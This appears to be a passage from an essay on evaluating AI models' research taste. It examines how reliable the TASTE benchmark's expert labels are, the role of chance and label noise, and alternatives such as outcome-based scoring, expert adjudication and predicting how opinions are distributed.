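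Chance could plausibly explain the differences between models. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The 19 models in the original study averaged 52%, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, the same as if all 19 were guessing. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's overall score is therefore weak evidence of any skill at the task, and a score slightly below 50% is weak evidence that a newer model has got worse.

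Fable 5 still seems to have some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. When it could see the questions, it also matched 69% of the labels for the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, it matched only 31%. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on these pairs, so part of the low score comes from a misplaced emphasis that a different prompt can reduce. The wording of the task also affects the score. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 51% when it had to predict a particular researcher's preference, but 62% when it gave its own.

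Noise in the labels cannot fully explain the scores. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and all researchers are equally accurate, with independent errors. If each is right with probability r, two of them agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which equals 0.77 when r is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right only about 64% of the time.

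But this calculation assumes there is a correct answer. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions. About 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Rereading the proposal would settle the misunderstandings and an experiment might settle the factual disputes, but neither would determine how much weight novelty should get.

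Models and researchers seem to weigh these qualities differently. Five leading models usually preferred the proposal they rated as more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but their importance ratings barely predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices moderately well (0.36 to 0.51) but had little positive correlation with the models' own choices. The models could apparently recognize what the researchers valued but did not use it to make their own choices.

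It is also unclear whose values the labels represent. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. In 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores contradicted the label. Fable 5 matched the label in nine of these pairs and the other researchers in seven, but 16 pairs are too few to show whether it agrees more with the wider group than with the person who set the label.

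The gap between models and researchers is uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them the researchers' estimated agreement drops to 70%, while Fable 5 scores 62%. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, whereas each model judged alone. TASTE gives good evidence that models did not reliably reproduce these researchers' considered preferences, but much weaker evidence that the models would choose less useful research.

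### Replacing or improving the labels

Where a formal check is possible, as with mathematical proofs, it is better than a human label. But there is no formal definition of a worthwhile research proposal.

Later outcomes can settle many questions of fact. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgments about research against experimental results instead of expert opinion, and its best model beat the expert baseline. This shows how much the choice of ground truth can matter, but the tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the two results do not contradict each other. Outcomes are also biased, because they are available only for work that somebody carried out. They cannot show that a proposal everybody rejected was good.

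Some outcomes are themselves human judgments, made later. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a 2025 snapshot of the literature and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across four fields and more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of research but fell well short on concrete approaches. This comparison penalizes a model for proposing something nobody tried, even if it would have worked. Citation counts have a similar weakness, because they partly measure what is fashionable.

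In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) favours giving AI systems more safety tasks with easily measured results, but notes that human researchers would still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

Expert adjudication, in which specialists re-examine doubtful labels, works well for facts if the specialists know which labels to check. In the invented test, now with 1,000 questions and 100 wrong labels, the 95% accurate model disagrees with 140 labels. The label is wrong in 95 of these cases and the model in the other 45. If specialists check only the 140 disagreements and always judge them correctly, they will correct all but five of the wrong labels. The accurate model then scores 95.5% and the copier 90.5%, so the two are ranked correctly.

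If the experts had instead looked for disagreements with the copier, they would have found none. Experts should therefore compare the labels with the answers of several models that make different mistakes, and also review a random sample of the labels on which everyone agrees.

For judgments of quality, adjudication is slower and may discard the most interesting cases. The scoring and discussion sessions for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced 92 usable pairs. Filtering for confidence and large score differences made the labels more consistent, but the resulting test barely covers close decisions, where a second opinion would be most useful. Wu and colleagues similarly require at least three experts per pair and at least 60% agreement.

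When people really disagree, researchers can keep all the answers and ask a model to predict their distribution. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a model that assigns the popular answer a probability of 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits. A model that assigns it 99% has a cross-entropy of 2.67 bits. A test that counted only majority answers would score both models equally.

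Estimating what share of a group holds a preference requires far more people than most datasets include. If 60% of all safety researchers preferred one of two proposals, four chosen at random would split evenly 35% of the time, and most of the four would prefer the other proposal 18% of the time. With 100 researchers chosen at random, the measured share would usually fall within ten percentage points of the true one.
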